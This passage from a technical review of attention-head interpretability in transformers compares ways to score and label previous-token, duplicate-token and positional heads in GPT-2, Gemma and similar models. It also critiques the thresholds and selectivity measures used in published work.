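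Years are even rarer. If the range of 20,001 tokens included every three-digit number, a "1" followed by a three-digit token would occur about once in 400,000 adjacent pairs. A set of 128 random sequences of 100 tokens has 12,672 adjacent pairs, so the chance that it contains a year is about 1 in 30. Repeating each sequence doesn't help, since the second half contains the same pairs.

When this head attends from a line break to an earlier one, it is attending to an earlier copy of the same token, so it would also get a duplicate-token score on text with many short lines. Whether it looks more like a duplicate-token head or a previous-token head therefore depends on the text.

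Luger and colleagues checked that the three behaviours were distinct inside the head. They took pairs of tokens where the head produced large outputs and plotted its queries, keys and outputs in a few dimensions. The pairs formed separate clusters for years, words and line breaks. The researchers treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, not proof, but together with the examples, this is good evidence that one head performs several unrelated functions.

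#### A survey of all 144 heads

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) surveys the attention heads in GPT-2 small without starting from target cells. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a combination of a few patterns, called features, each of which ideally has a recognisable meaning. For each head, they use the autoencoder's weights to find the ten features the head contributes to most, then inspect those features by hand.

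Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly had features for single tokens and pairs of tokens, with some for particular verbs, parts of names and the wider context. Features became more abstract in the middle layers, then less abstract towards the end. The strongest duplicate-token heads are also in the early layers, so the simple scores cover a part of the model where simple descriptions often work.

The survey results match the random-token scores for the clearest heads. All ten of L4H11's features suggested a previous-token head. Nine of L0H5's ten features suggested a duplicate-token head, as did eight of L3H0's. The person who grouped the features mostly didn't know which heads earlier research had labelled, so the survey is fairly independent evidence. It also supports the duplicate-token label for L3H0, which had done poorly in Balogh's ranking.

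By contrast, the top six features for L0H1 all concerned the word "of". Four heads with previous-token scores of 0.33 to 0.41 on random tokens (L2H5, L2H9, L3H2 and L3H6) had features such as what follows "under" or "between", or what an organisation did after the text named it. These descriptions don't necessarily contradict the scores, because a head that copies the previous token forward can produce a feature for "the word after *under*".

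Only 14 of the 144 heads had ten closely related features, which suggests that more than 90% of the heads have at least two roles. The true share may be higher, because ten features may not include a role that a head performs rarely. Some heads in the IOI circuit had no features that matched their role there. A broad survey of ordinary text can therefore miss a role that targeted sentences reveal easily, and those sentences can miss the head's other roles.

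### What ordinary text can hide

Luger and colleagues also describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that they couldn't understand from dataset examples alone. It attended between places, people and teams, with no obvious rule. When the researchers typed in their own sentences, they noticed that the head picked the item that didn't belong. For example, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

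To test this, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The rule was still hard to see in ordinary text, where many examples were not about places and the head evidently did other things as well.

In one example, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had moved information about Zambia to the position of the "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Anyone who labelled heads by the tokens they attend to would have missed this, because the relevant information was not in the token itself.

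Changing one word in a real passage combines the advantages of the two approaches, because the passage is a case that matters in ordinary use and the change lets us test one idea about it. Luger and colleagues did something similar for split years by trying different years in a fixed prompt. The head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the dataset examples nor the analysis of individual examples had shown.

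Random tokens give more control because they remove almost every cue except position and repetition. A high score on them is good evidence that a head can respond to position or repetition without help from meaning or grammar. Natural text is better evidence of how often the head does so in practice, and of what else it does. A search for general mechanisms can reasonably start with random tokens, while a study of one task should start with text from that task, as Wang and colleagues did.

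### A procedure that uses both

The following steps need only attention patterns, apart from the reading in step 5, and they work for any model small enough to run many times:

1. Run the model on at least 100 unrepeated random sequences of 200 tokens, leaving out the rarest tokens. Record each head's previous-token score, identity score and offset profile.
2. Run it on repeated random sequences with several periods, such as 10, 25 and 100, and on versions with the second half shuffled. Record the duplicate-token score at each distance, and compare it with the attention to the same offset in step 1.
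3. Run it on several hundred passages of ordinary text of the kind the model will handle. Split the duplicate-token scores by distance and by common and uncommon words. Split the previous-token scores by whether the two tokens belong to the same word.
4. Make a list of the heads that stand out on *either* kind of input. Requiring both would exclude L0H10 and perhaps L1H11.
5. For each head whose results disagree, read the passages where it attends most strongly, along with some chosen at random. The strongest examples alone can make a head look more consistent than it is.
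6. Turn the best guess into pairs of sentences that differ in one token, or make the same kind of change in real passages. Measure attention to the same position in both versions.

The pattern of results from the first three steps suggests what to try in the last two:

| Random tokens | Ordinary text | Possible reasons | What to vary next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The head follows a general rule and uses it often | Distance, to find the head's range |
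| High | Low | Copies are rare or far apart, or other targets attract more attention | The competing tokens, including the first position |
| Low | High | The head needs certain words, short distances or a real context | Word type and distance, one at a time |
| Low | Low on average, high in a few passages | The trigger is rare | The passages with the highest attention, one word at a time |

L1H11 belongs in the third row, and the next step is to measure the two unknown cells in its table. L3H0 falls between the first two rows because it scores high on random tokens and lower in sentences, with a selectivity of 15 on Wikipedia. For L3H0, the shuffled sequences in step 2 should come before any new sentences, because one run could show whether its high random-token score depends on matching neighbours.

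## Testing whether position or content drives the attention

A high previous-token score shows where a head attends, but not why. At least three things could lead a head to the previous token:

- position information that the model supplies, such as GPT-2's position embeddings (learned vectors that mark each position in the residual stream);
- something that earlier layers wrote at the previous position;
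- a relationship between tokens that are often adjacent, such as the split words and years that the Claude Haiku 3.5 head links.

A position-driven head has an attention pattern that depends on positions and hardly changes with the tokens. A fixed-offset score can't identify such heads, because all three causes can produce the same score. The cause affects how the head behaves in other settings. For example, a head that relies on earlier layers may stop attending to its usual target when a researcher intervenes on those layers.

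### Comparing patterns across inputs

If positions alone determine a head's pattern, the pattern should be the same on every text of a given length. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, measured how far heads depart from this. They paused the training of a GPT-type model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads, ran it on 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and computed each head's variance:

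$$\text{var}(h) = \frac{1}{(N-1)\,T^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i,j}\left(A^{(n)}_{ij}-\bar{A}_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, $T$ their length, $A^{(n)}$ the head's pattern on text $n$, and $\bar{A}$ its average pattern. A head with exactly the same pattern on every text scores 0.

Li and colleagues then approximated the average pattern with one preference per absolute position, $\alpha_j$, and one per distance, $\rho_{i-j}$:

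$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_j+\rho_{i-j}}}{\sum_{w\le i}e^{\alpha_w+\rho_{i-w}}}$$

An attention sink at the first position gives a large $\alpha_0$, and a previous-token head gives a large $\rho_1$. The fit can therefore distinguish a sink from a preference for distant tokens, even though the two look alike in an offset profile. It also uses only 8,192 numbers to describe a pattern of 8.4 million cells. But a good fit doesn't show that a head is position-driven, because the fit describes only the average pattern, and the head could vary a great deal around that average.

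Most of the heads with the lowest variance were not fixed-offset heads. Li and colleagues compared the 36 heads they selected for low variance with other heads from the same layers, using query positions in the second half of each text. They measured normalised entropy, which is 1 when a head spreads its attention evenly and 0 when it attends to a single token. The low-variance heads scored 0.837, against 0.678 for the others. A head that gave 0.9 of its attention to the previous token and spread the rest over 3,000 positions would score about 0.14.

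The low-variance heads gave 19.0% of their attention to the latest 64 tokens, against 40.7% for the others. An even spread would give those tokens about 2%, so the low-variance heads still favoured recent text, but only loosely. They didn't use the first token as an attention sink either, since it received just 0.023% of their attention. So a head can be nearly independent of the input without preferring any single offset. But these are group averages, and the 36 low-variance heads could include a few sharp previous-token heads.

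The variance formula itself favours diffuse heads, because small weights can't produce large squared differences. Li and colleagues also tried a score based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far each row's distribution of attention is from the average row. The two scores can rank heads in opposite orders. Consider two made-up heads in a row with 1,000 positions:

| Head | Squared differences in the row | KL divergence |
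|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.002 each to a different random half of the positions on every text | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| Gives the previous token 0.9 on half the texts and 0.7 on the rest, and spreads the remainder evenly | 0.010 | 0.03 |

The first head changes its targets completely from text to text but has a tenth of the second head's variance. Variance worked better for choosing which heads to replace in all six of Li and colleagues' comparisons. The KL score is safer for deciding whether a head is position-driven, and a variance score used for that purpose should at least come with the head's entropy.

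#### Swapping parts of the text

A more direct test is to move the content and check whether the attention moves with it. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) call a head positional if its raw scores stay in place when the keys change places, and symbolic if the scores move with the keys. In practice, they divide a prompt into blocks, swap two of them, and compare the average attention to each location before and after the swap.

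Suppose a head gives one block six times as much attention as another. If the same location still gets six times as much after the blocks are swapped, the head's positional score is 1 and its symbolic score is 0.32. If the attention follows the content, the scores are reversed. Both scores are cosine similarities, so they depend on the ratio of attention between the blocks and not on the total. A head that gives the two blocks equal attention scores 1 on both. Urrutia and colleagues proved that a head can be fully positional and fully symbolic at once only if its raw scores for all the earlier positions are equal.

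They applied the test to Google's Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that listed 256 people and their favourite colours. Heads in early layers were mostly positional and heads in late layers mostly symbolic.

The test measures attention from the last token of the prompt. A previous-token head gives nearly all of that attention to the final block, so swapping earlier blocks with each other reveals little about the head.

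Second, the formal definition keeps the query fixed, so a head could count as positional even if the current token determines the offset. For example, the head might attend two tokens back from nouns and one token back from verbs. Li and colleagues' variance would detect this, because different texts have different tokens at the same query position.

Third, the result can depend on whether the researcher swaps vectors or tokens. The formal definition swaps the vectors that enter the head, while *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), which uses the same scores, informally describes them as a test of moving the input tokens. In GPT-2, the vectors entering a head carry position information, so a head that depends on this information will look symbolic if the vectors are swapped. Swapping the tokens in the text leaves the position embeddings in place.

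### Removing one source of information

In the first layer of a model with position embeddings, researchers can leave out either the token embeddings or the position embeddings. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* does this for L0H3, a previous-token head in a two-layer model available through TransformerLens. It averages its measurements over sequences of random tokens that start with BOS.

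The query at position 8 puts nearly all its attention on position 7 when given only position embeddings, and nearly all on BOS when given only token embeddings. With both, most of the attention is split between BOS and position 7, and positions 6 and 8 get about 0.07 each. The position embeddings account for the attention to the previous token, and the token embeddings account for the attention sink at BOS. An ordinary previous-token score would mix the two effects and make the position mechanism look weaker than it is.

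Another head in the same layer mostly attends two tokens back. With position embeddings only, it puts about 0.59 of its attention there, 0.28 on the previous token and about 0.10 on the token three back. Adding the token embeddings spreads its attention over roughly the last five tokens. This head is also position-driven, but no single offset describes it well.

The test is harder to interpret in later layers, where removing the token embeddings also changes the outputs of all earlier layers. A gentler method is to average the position embeddings in groups of ten. GPT-2 small has 1,024 of these embeddings, one for each position. After averaging, ten neighbouring positions share the same embedding, so the position embeddings alone no longer identify which of the ten is the previous token.

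Blurring barely changes the patterns of the previous-token heads L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11. The model's output also stays nearly the same, and performance starts to break down only with groups of 50 to 100. Two heads in the first layer, L0H4 and L0H7, seem to depend on the exact embeddings. The later heads have another source of position information, so these results don't show that they are content-driven.

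#### Position information from earlier layers

Because of the causal mask, a head that attends evenly to all available tokens writes a slightly different average at each position. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) found that vectors at nearby positions are more alike than vectors far apart, even in models without position encodings. The pattern can appear before training, so the mask alone can produce it. Later heads could use these similarities to identify nearby tokens.

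To see what GPT-2's early layers add, one can run the model on a single token repeated 1,024 times. Subtracting the average vector from the residual stream leaves a vector for each position, and each position's vector is nearly the same whichever token is repeated. Averaging *these* vectors in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly disrupts its attention pattern, but doing the same just before L4H11 has little effect.

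L2H2 therefore does depend on position information, but on the version in the residual stream after the early layers have modified it. The proposed mechanism has three parts:

1. Near the query position, later positions get higher raw scores.
2. The causal mask removes all positions after the current one.
3. The head gives a low raw score to any token that matches the current one, which rules out the current position and leaves the previous token with the highest score.

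In the made-up example below, raw scores rise by 1 per position up to 4 at the current token, and matching the current token lowers a score by 5.

| Case | Current token | Previous token | Two back | Three back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising scores only | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| With the penalty for matching tokens | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| The same, when the previous token is a copy of the current one | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

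The last row implies that a doubled word should make the head skip a token, which researchers can test. Similarly, L4H11's pattern is disrupted where the same token appears twice in a row in a prompt. On this account, early previous-token heads use position to favour recent tokens and content to rule out the current one, so neither "positional" nor "content-based" describes them fully.

L4H11, the sharpest previous-token head in GPT-2 small, seems to work differently. Its raw scores peak at the previous token, and it appears to combine signals from L2H2 and at least five other early heads. Stopping every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3 also disrupts L4H11's pattern. These results suggest that L4H11 depends mainly on the output of earlier layers. The evidence comes largely from attention patterns on individual prompts. Measuring the previous-token score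 before and after each change, over many texts, would provide much stronger evidence.

Researchers can also estimate the position information at any layer from ordinary text. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits the vector at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

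Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions, $\text{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over text $c$ minus $\mu$. The last term is the remainder. To extend the position-only test beyond the first layer, one could give a later head only $\mu + \text{pos}_t$ as input. If the head still attended to the previous token, average position information would be enough to produce the pattern.

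### Replacing the pattern with a fixed one

Another approach is to give a head the same attention pattern on every text and measure how much worse the model performs. The values still come from the current text, so the head still moves information, but the tokens no longer affect where it attends. Redwood Research ran a test of this kind when it replaced a head's pattern with exact previous-token attention.

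The method developed from attempts to simplify translation models. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) trained models in which seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer had fixed patterns. Three attended to the previous, current or next token, and the other four attended to broader regions of the sentence. On English–German translation, the fixed patterns scored 24.63 BLEU, which was not statistically significantly different from an ordinary model's 25.02. With little training data, they raised the Vietnamese–English score from 26.15 to 29.16.

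Disabling the previous-word heads in the English–German model lowered its translation score by 3.05 points, more than disabling any other group. Disabling the current-word heads made almost no difference. These models had fixed attention patterns from the start of training, so the results show that such patterns are enough for good translation, but not that position drives the heads in ordinary models.

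*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which had already been trained with ordinary attention. The researchers replaced each head's attention pattern with its average over many texts, left the models' other weights unchanged, and trained a small classifier on top for each of six language tasks. Replacing every head lowered performance by 8% on average, and replacing half usually had little effect. Better-performing models lost more performance than weaker ones.

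The loss also depended on the task. In the smaller RoBERTa model, the score for labelling parts of speech stayed at 0.93, while the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31. A head may therefore look position-driven on one task because its responses to content don't affect performance on that task.

About 90% of the RoBERTa averages had a diagonal pattern, with most attention on the current token or its neighbours. A head that attends to grammatically related words will also have a broad diagonal in its average if those words are usually close by, so the pattern doesn't show that 90% of the heads were position-driven.

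A small loss can also mean that the head contributes little. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaced attention patterns with short programs and found that programs attending mainly to the first token approximate many GPT-2 heads well. The heads whose patterns were easiest to reproduce were largely attention sinks, which the model could almost do without. A replacement test therefore needs a comparison with the head removed entirely.

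#### Replacement during training

Halfway through training, Li and colleagues replaced a quarter of a model's heads with the fitted averages of low-variance heads, then continued training. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose by 0.77% in the model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in the one with a billion. Replacing half the heads raised it by 2.49% and 2.03%, respectively.

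When Li and colleagues chose the heads at random, keeping the number in each layer the same, replacing a quarter of them hurt performance nearly twice as much as when they chose by variance. Variance therefore helps identify heads whose patterns can be held fixed with little loss in performance.

However, the final increases in perplexity were small partly because the model adapted. Replacing a quarter of the heads at the end of training, with no chance to adapt, raised perplexity by 8.17%. In a single control run at the 25% rate, random preferences for positions and distances raised it by about 0.77%, compared with 0.66% for the fitted averages. If a nearly arbitrary pattern does almost as well, a small increase after further training can't show that the original pattern was position-driven.

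Replacing one head at a time without further training is a better test of an individual head. In a similar model, Li and colleagues found that this raised perplexity by an average of 0.058% for the quarter of heads with the lowest variance. Replacing 36 heads together raised it by about 5% before the model adapted, more than twice the sum of 36 such increases. Heads can evidently compensate for one another, so a small increase from replacing one head is weaker evidence than it appears.

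The test is most informative when removing a head hurts the model's performance a lot but replacing its attention pattern with its average pattern hurts little. The model then uses the head but doesn't need the tokens to direct its attention. If neither change hurts much, the test gives little evidence about whether position or content drives the attention. If using the average pattern hurts a lot, the head's response to content probably matters, whether or not removing the head also hurts.

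### How rotary encoding changes the tests

Many newer models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, have no position embeddings to delete or blur. They use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which acts on queries and keys inside each head. RoPE divides each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with some pairs rotating faster than others. The raw score between a query and a key depends on the difference between their rotations, and therefore on the distance between the two tokens as well as their content.

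If the queries and keys are the same for every token before rotation, the content has no effect and the raw score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k a_k\cos\big(g_k(i-j)+\varphi_k\big)$$

where $g_k$ is the rotation per token for pair $k$, and $a_k$ and $\varphi_k$ depend on the query and key. Setting $\varphi_k = -g_k$ makes every cosine peak at a distance of 1, which is the previous token.

In the standard setup, the fastest pair rotates by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. Suppose a head uses only the fastest pair, and its raw score peaks at 20 on the previous token. The tokens on either side of that one score 10.8, so each gets about a ten-thousandth as much attention. The slowest pair would give all three tokens almost exactly the same score.

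One fast pair isn't enough because it nearly completes a full turn every six tokens, so the token seven positions back would score 19.2 and get 45% as much attention as the previous token. Using several pairs with different speeds removes most of these false peaks.

*Round and Round We Go!* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that rotary encoding can make previous-token attention as sharp as required for any fixed maximum length. It also proves that a head without position encoding can't do this for every input. If two positions hold identical vectors, their keys are also identical, so the head can't attend to one more than the other. The proof is compatible with the findings on GPT-2's later heads, because earlier layers can write different information at two copies of the same token.

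In the first layer of Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that a previous-token head and a current-token head relied heavily on the fastest pairs. High use of these pairs suggests that a head is position-driven but doesn't prove it, because the Gemma head that attends to a preceding apostrophe also uses fast pairs to find the previous position. That head seems to use slow pairs to attend to BOS when there is no apostrophe.

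#### Tests on three rotary models

In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on fixed-offset heads in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They selected heads whose average attention at one offset, from the current token to four tokens back, was at least 0.1 on texts of 6,000 tokens.

First, they replaced the texts with random tokens. Scores were generally similar or higher, and most heads kept more than half of their original score. This rules out word pieces and grammar as the main cause of the scores for most heads. But a head that lost nearly half of its score would still have passed this test, and content may have contributed to the part it lost.

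Second, they examined the queries and keys before rotation. In each model, either the queries or the keys of these heads pointed in almost the same direction for every token, on average. If both do, that is strong evidence that position drives the attention, but if only the keys do, the current token could still influence which offset the head attends to.

Third, they left some of the pairs unrotated. Doing this to a few of the fastest pairs lowered the fixed-offset scores most, and doing it to the slowest pairs had the least effect. This is the closest equivalent to blurring GPT-2's position embeddings, and it has the advantage of changing only the head under test.

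The corresponding tests for the two kinds of model are:

| Purpose | Learned position embeddings | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Compare patterns across inputs | Use varied texts and random tokens | The same |
| Weaken position information | Blur the embeddings, then the position vectors at later layers | Leave some pairs unrotated |
| Remove token information | Run the first layer on position embeddings alone | Replace all queries and keys with their averages before rotation |
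| Fix the pattern | Use the head's average pattern, and compare with removing the head | The same |

Rotary models also have a causal mask, so their early layers can still write position information into the residual stream. Leaving pairs unrotated inside one head doesn't remove that information. If the head's fixed-offset score stays high with the pairs unrotated, the next step is to blur the average position vectors at its input, as with L2H2.

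## Turning scores into labels

Labeling a head by its score requires choosing a threshold. In GPT-2 small, the threshold largely determines how many previous-token heads the model appears to have, but it matters much less for duplicate-token heads. The table lists the ten highest scores of each type that Yamagiwa and colleagues found on repeated random sequences.

| Rank | Previous-token score | Duplicate-token score |
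|---|---|---|
| 1 | L4H11, 0.988 | L0H5, 0.703 |
| 2 | L3H7, 0.533 | L3H0, 0.660 |
| 3 | L6H8, 0.490 | L0H1, 0.133 |
| 4 | L2H2, 0.485 | L7H1, 0.045 |
| 5 | L5H6, 0.422 | L5H10, 0.042 |
| 6 | L3H2, 0.408 | L7H2, 0.039 |
| 7 | L2H9, 0.362 | L1H11, 0.030 |
| 8 | L3H8, 0.344 | L8H1, 0.026 |
| 9 | L2H5, 0.339 | L7H7, 0.025 |
| 10 | L3H6, 0.330 | L9H0, 0.023 |

A cutoff of 0.5 labels two heads as previous-token heads, 0.4 labels six, and 0.33 labels all ten. There is little reason in the scores to prefer any of these cutoffs, because below L3H7 the scores fall in steps of at most 0.063.

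The second-highest duplicate-token score is 0.660 and the third-highest is 0.133, so any cutoff between 0.14 and 0.66 labels the same two heads. Any cutoff between 0.05 and 0.13 labels three. Previous-token labels are more sensitive to the cutoff: 0.2 labels at least ten heads, while 0.6 labels only one.

### How one published list came about

Yamagiwa and colleagues started from the labels that Wang and colleagues had given to heads in the IOI circuit. They then took the ten heads with the highest previous-token scores and the ten with the highest induction scores, and gave the matching label to any that had no label yet. This raised the number of previous-token heads from three to ten.

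They kept the number of duplicate-token heads at three, but replaced L0H10, which was outside the top ten, with L0H5, which had the highest score. They treated this class differently because its top three scores are much higher than the rest, while the other two sets of scores fall more gradually.

L0H1 is the doubtful one of the three. Its score of 0.133 is about three times the next lower score, but only a fifth of L3H0's. The evidence that L0H1 helps detect repeated names in the IOI task is a better reason for the label than its score.

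Heads that already had a label were skipped, so the induction class leaves out some heads with higher induction scores than those it includes. L5H0 became an induction head with a score of 0.425, while L10H1, L9H9 and L9H6 scored 0.437 to 0.474 but kept the labels they had for copying names. This is reasonable for a diagram that gives each head one colour.

Balogh counts 11 previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, all in layers 2 to 6. The ten heads on Yamagiwa and colleagues' list are in the same layers. Getting 11 heads from their scores would require a cutoff of 0.330 or lower. The similar counts are weak evidence, though, because a top-ten rule can't label more than ten heads. For induction heads, the two counts are 16 and 6. Comparing which heads are on each list would be more informative than comparing counts.

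### Fixed cuts, top tens and largest gaps

Applying simple rules to Yamagiwa and colleagues' scores gives very different numbers of heads:

| Rule | Previous-token | Duplicate-token | Induction | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Score of at least 0.4 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Score of at least 0.1 | 10 or more | 3 | 10 or more | 10 or more |
| Top ten | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
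| Heads above the largest gap in the top ten | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

A fixed cutoff is the easiest rule to repeat on another model. Voita and colleagues' 90% rule is a fixed cutoff applied to a count instead of an average. But such a cutoff can give different labels to almost identical heads. A cutoff at 0.41 would separate L5H6 from L3H2, although their scores differ by only 0.014.

A fixed threshold can also return no heads at all, so it can be tested on an untrained model. Balogh applied fixed criteria for heads that detect repeated tokens to a randomly initialised copy of GPT-2 small and found none.

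A top-ten rule always fails this check because it finds ten heads in any model. In the trained model, it would label L9H0 a duplicate-token head for giving 2.3% of its attention to earlier copies. The rule is useful for choosing which heads to examine further when a researcher has time for only ten.

Cutting at the largest gap avoids choosing a number in advance, but one unusual head can determine the result. L4H11 scores so far above the others that it becomes the only previous-token head. If we took L4H11 out of the model, the largest gap would fall after L2H2, so the label would go to L3H7, L6H8 and L2H2, even though nothing about those three heads had changed.

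A wide gap between the scores above and below a cutoff makes the number of selected heads stable, but it doesn't guarantee that their label is right. Balogh's criteria required a head's attention to earlier copies of a token to be more than 3 times a baseline. Four heads had ratios of 51 to 146, and the next highest had 2.7, so any cutoff from 3 to 50 would have picked the same four. Balogh moved one of them, L3H0, to a different class after a further test. That decision is open to question, as discussed earlier, but the gap in ratios could not show which class was correct.

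### One label per head, or several

Some studies give each head only the label for which it scores highest. L0H1 would then be labeled an identity head, because it scored 0.918 for identity and 0.133 for duplicate tokens above. A list of duplicate-token heads made this way would leave out L0H1, even though it helps detect repeated names in the IOI circuit.

Scores must also cover the same rows to be comparable across classes. L0H5's identity score of 0.639 covers the whole sequence, while its duplicate-token score of 0.703 covers only the second half, where tokens have an earlier copy. In those rows, L0H5 gives the copy more than twice as much attention as the current token, even though the two scores are close.

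The alternative is to decide each label separately, so that a head can have several or none. With a cutoff of 0.5, L0H5 is both a duplicate-token head and an identity head, which describes its behaviour better than either label alone. The class counts can then add up to more than the number of heads in the model, so a pie chart of head types would be misleading.

### Selectivity

A raw score of 0.33 is more impressive when chance would give 0.007 than when it would give 0.20. Selectivity corrects for this by dividing the attention to the target by a baseline, the even share. For the duplicate-token scores above, the even share is about 0.007. The previous-token score also covers the early rows, which have few cells, so its even share is higher, about 0.025.

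By this measure, L0H1 is further above chance than L3H6, despite its lower raw score. L0H1's duplicate-token score of 0.133 is about 19 times the even share, while L3H6's previous-token score of 0.330 is about 13 times.

Researchers have used at least three baselines. Two are the even share and the same head's attention to other positions in the same row. Balogh used a third, the average attention from a token that doesn't repeat to a random earlier position. A paper may report a score against any of them as "times baseline", but they can give very different numbers for the same head.

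### Testing the average against a threshold

Pande and colleagues wanted one score for every type of head, along with a statistical test for assigning labels. They call the set of target tokens a sieve. For a query position $i$ in a text of $n$ tokens with target set $S$, the sieve bias is the average attention to a target token divided by the average attention to any token:

$$\beta = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}A_{ij}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}A_{ij}} = \frac{n}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}A_{ij}$$

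The second form follows because each row sums to 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly has a sieve bias of 1 for every target set.

They trained a BERT-base model, adapted it to four language tasks, and scored its 144 heads on 1,000 texts per task. The four main target sets were nearby tokens, grammatically related tokens, tokens in the same sentence, and the special tokens [CLS] and [SEP]. A head got a label if a one-sided test showed that its average sieve bias exceeded a threshold $\tau$:

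$$z = \frac{\bar{\beta}-\tau}{s/\sqrt{N}} > 1.645$$

Here $\bar{\beta}$ is the average over $N$ texts and $s$ is the standard deviation between texts. The value 1.645 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. Pande and colleagues set $\tau$ to 3 because the average sieve bias over all heads, roles and texts was about 2.8, which they rounded up.

#### How much attention a threshold of 3 requires

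The "nearby" set can include the current token and two on either side, five in all. Rearranging the formula gives the attention that these five tokens need for a sieve bias of 3:

| Tokens in the text | Attention needed on the five targets |
|---|---|
| 15 | 100% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 128 | 12% |
| 512 | 3% |

In a text of 128 tokens, a head can therefore qualify as a local head while giving 88% of its attention to tokens that aren't nearby. In a text of fewer than 15 tokens, no head can reach the threshold. The sieve bias corrects for what an even spread of attention would give, but a head must still behave very differently on short and long texts to reach the same threshold.

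At the threshold, each token inside the sieve gets about 3.3 times as much attention as each token outside it in a 128-token text, and 9 times as much in a 20-token text. Pande and colleagues say the attention inside is three times the attention outside, which isn't quite right because the denominator averages over all tokens, including those inside the sieve.

#### What the test adds

A few texts with very high scores can make an average misleading. Pande and colleagues show a head whose average exceeds 3 but which fails the test, because its scores vary so much that the average is uncertain. The test is therefore better than comparing averages with a cutoff.

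But the test still uses the average, so with enough texts a head can pass because of a small share of extreme scores. Suppose a head has a sieve bias of 1 on 90% of texts and 25 on the other 10%. Its average is 3.4 and its standard deviation is 7.2. With 100 texts, $z$ is about 0.56 and the head fails. With 1,000 texts in the same proportions, $z$ is about 1.76 and it passes, although it still shows no preference on nine texts out of ten. Reporting the median, or the share of texts above the threshold, would reveal this.

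An average can also be significantly above the threshold but only slightly higher. If the standard deviation is 1, an average of 3.06 over 1,000 texts is significantly above a threshold of 3. On 128-token texts, that average corresponds to 12.0% of the attention, compared with 11.7% at the threshold. The test shows that the average is very probably above the threshold, but the researcher still has to justify the choice of threshold.

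Pande and colleagues support their threshold of 3 by noting that nearly all the p-values were close to 0 or 1, with only 1.8% between 0.05 and 0.95. This support is weaker than it seems, because with 1,000 texts and a standard deviation of 2, any average below about 2.9 or above about 3.1 gives a p-value outside that range. A threshold of 2 or 4 would probably have produced equally clear results. The p-values show that few averages fell very close to 3, but not that the heads form two natural groups.

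Testing many heads also produces some false labels by chance. If all 144 heads had true averages exactly at the threshold, about seven would pass at the 5% level. Balogh therefore divides the significance level by 144, lowering it to about 0.00035. This correction matters most when many heads are near the threshold.

#### Heads with several roles

Pande and colleagues tested for each role separately, so a head could have more than one. On average, 73% of heads qualified as attending to special tokens, and only 9% had no role. In a finer classification with nine roles, one head in the model adapted to a question-answering task had eight.

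The roles overlapped heavily. Between 42% and 89% of the grammatical heads were also local heads, depending on the task, and the local and grammatical scores had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. Pande and colleagues attribute the overlap to grammatically related words often being close together. In their data, heads that link words to subjects tended to attend to the next few tokens, and heads that link words to objects tended to attend to the previous few. Attention to a token that is both nearby and grammatically related counts towards both roles, so a head with two labels may have only one mechanism.

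The low threshold probably also contributes to these results. In a 128-token text, eight separate sets of five tokens could all reach a sieve bias of 3 at once, and a single special token needs only 2.3% of the attention to reach it. A head with many roles, which Pande and colleagues call "multi-skilled", may therefore be dividing its attention among many targets without favouring any strongly.

### Ratios in the millions

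*Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses much higher cuts. For most of its models, it takes sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair A B appears once and A appears again at the end. It measures attention from the final A to six kinds of target: the token after the earlier A, the previous token, an earlier copy, the first token, the current token and a group of nearby tokens. The printed formula for selectivity is

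$$\text{sel}(h) = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of target positions. Attention can't exceed 1, so this ratio can't exceed $T-k$, which is 255 for a single target. Yet the paper reports previous-token selectivities of about 1.1 million and 98 million for two heads in Pythia 1B.

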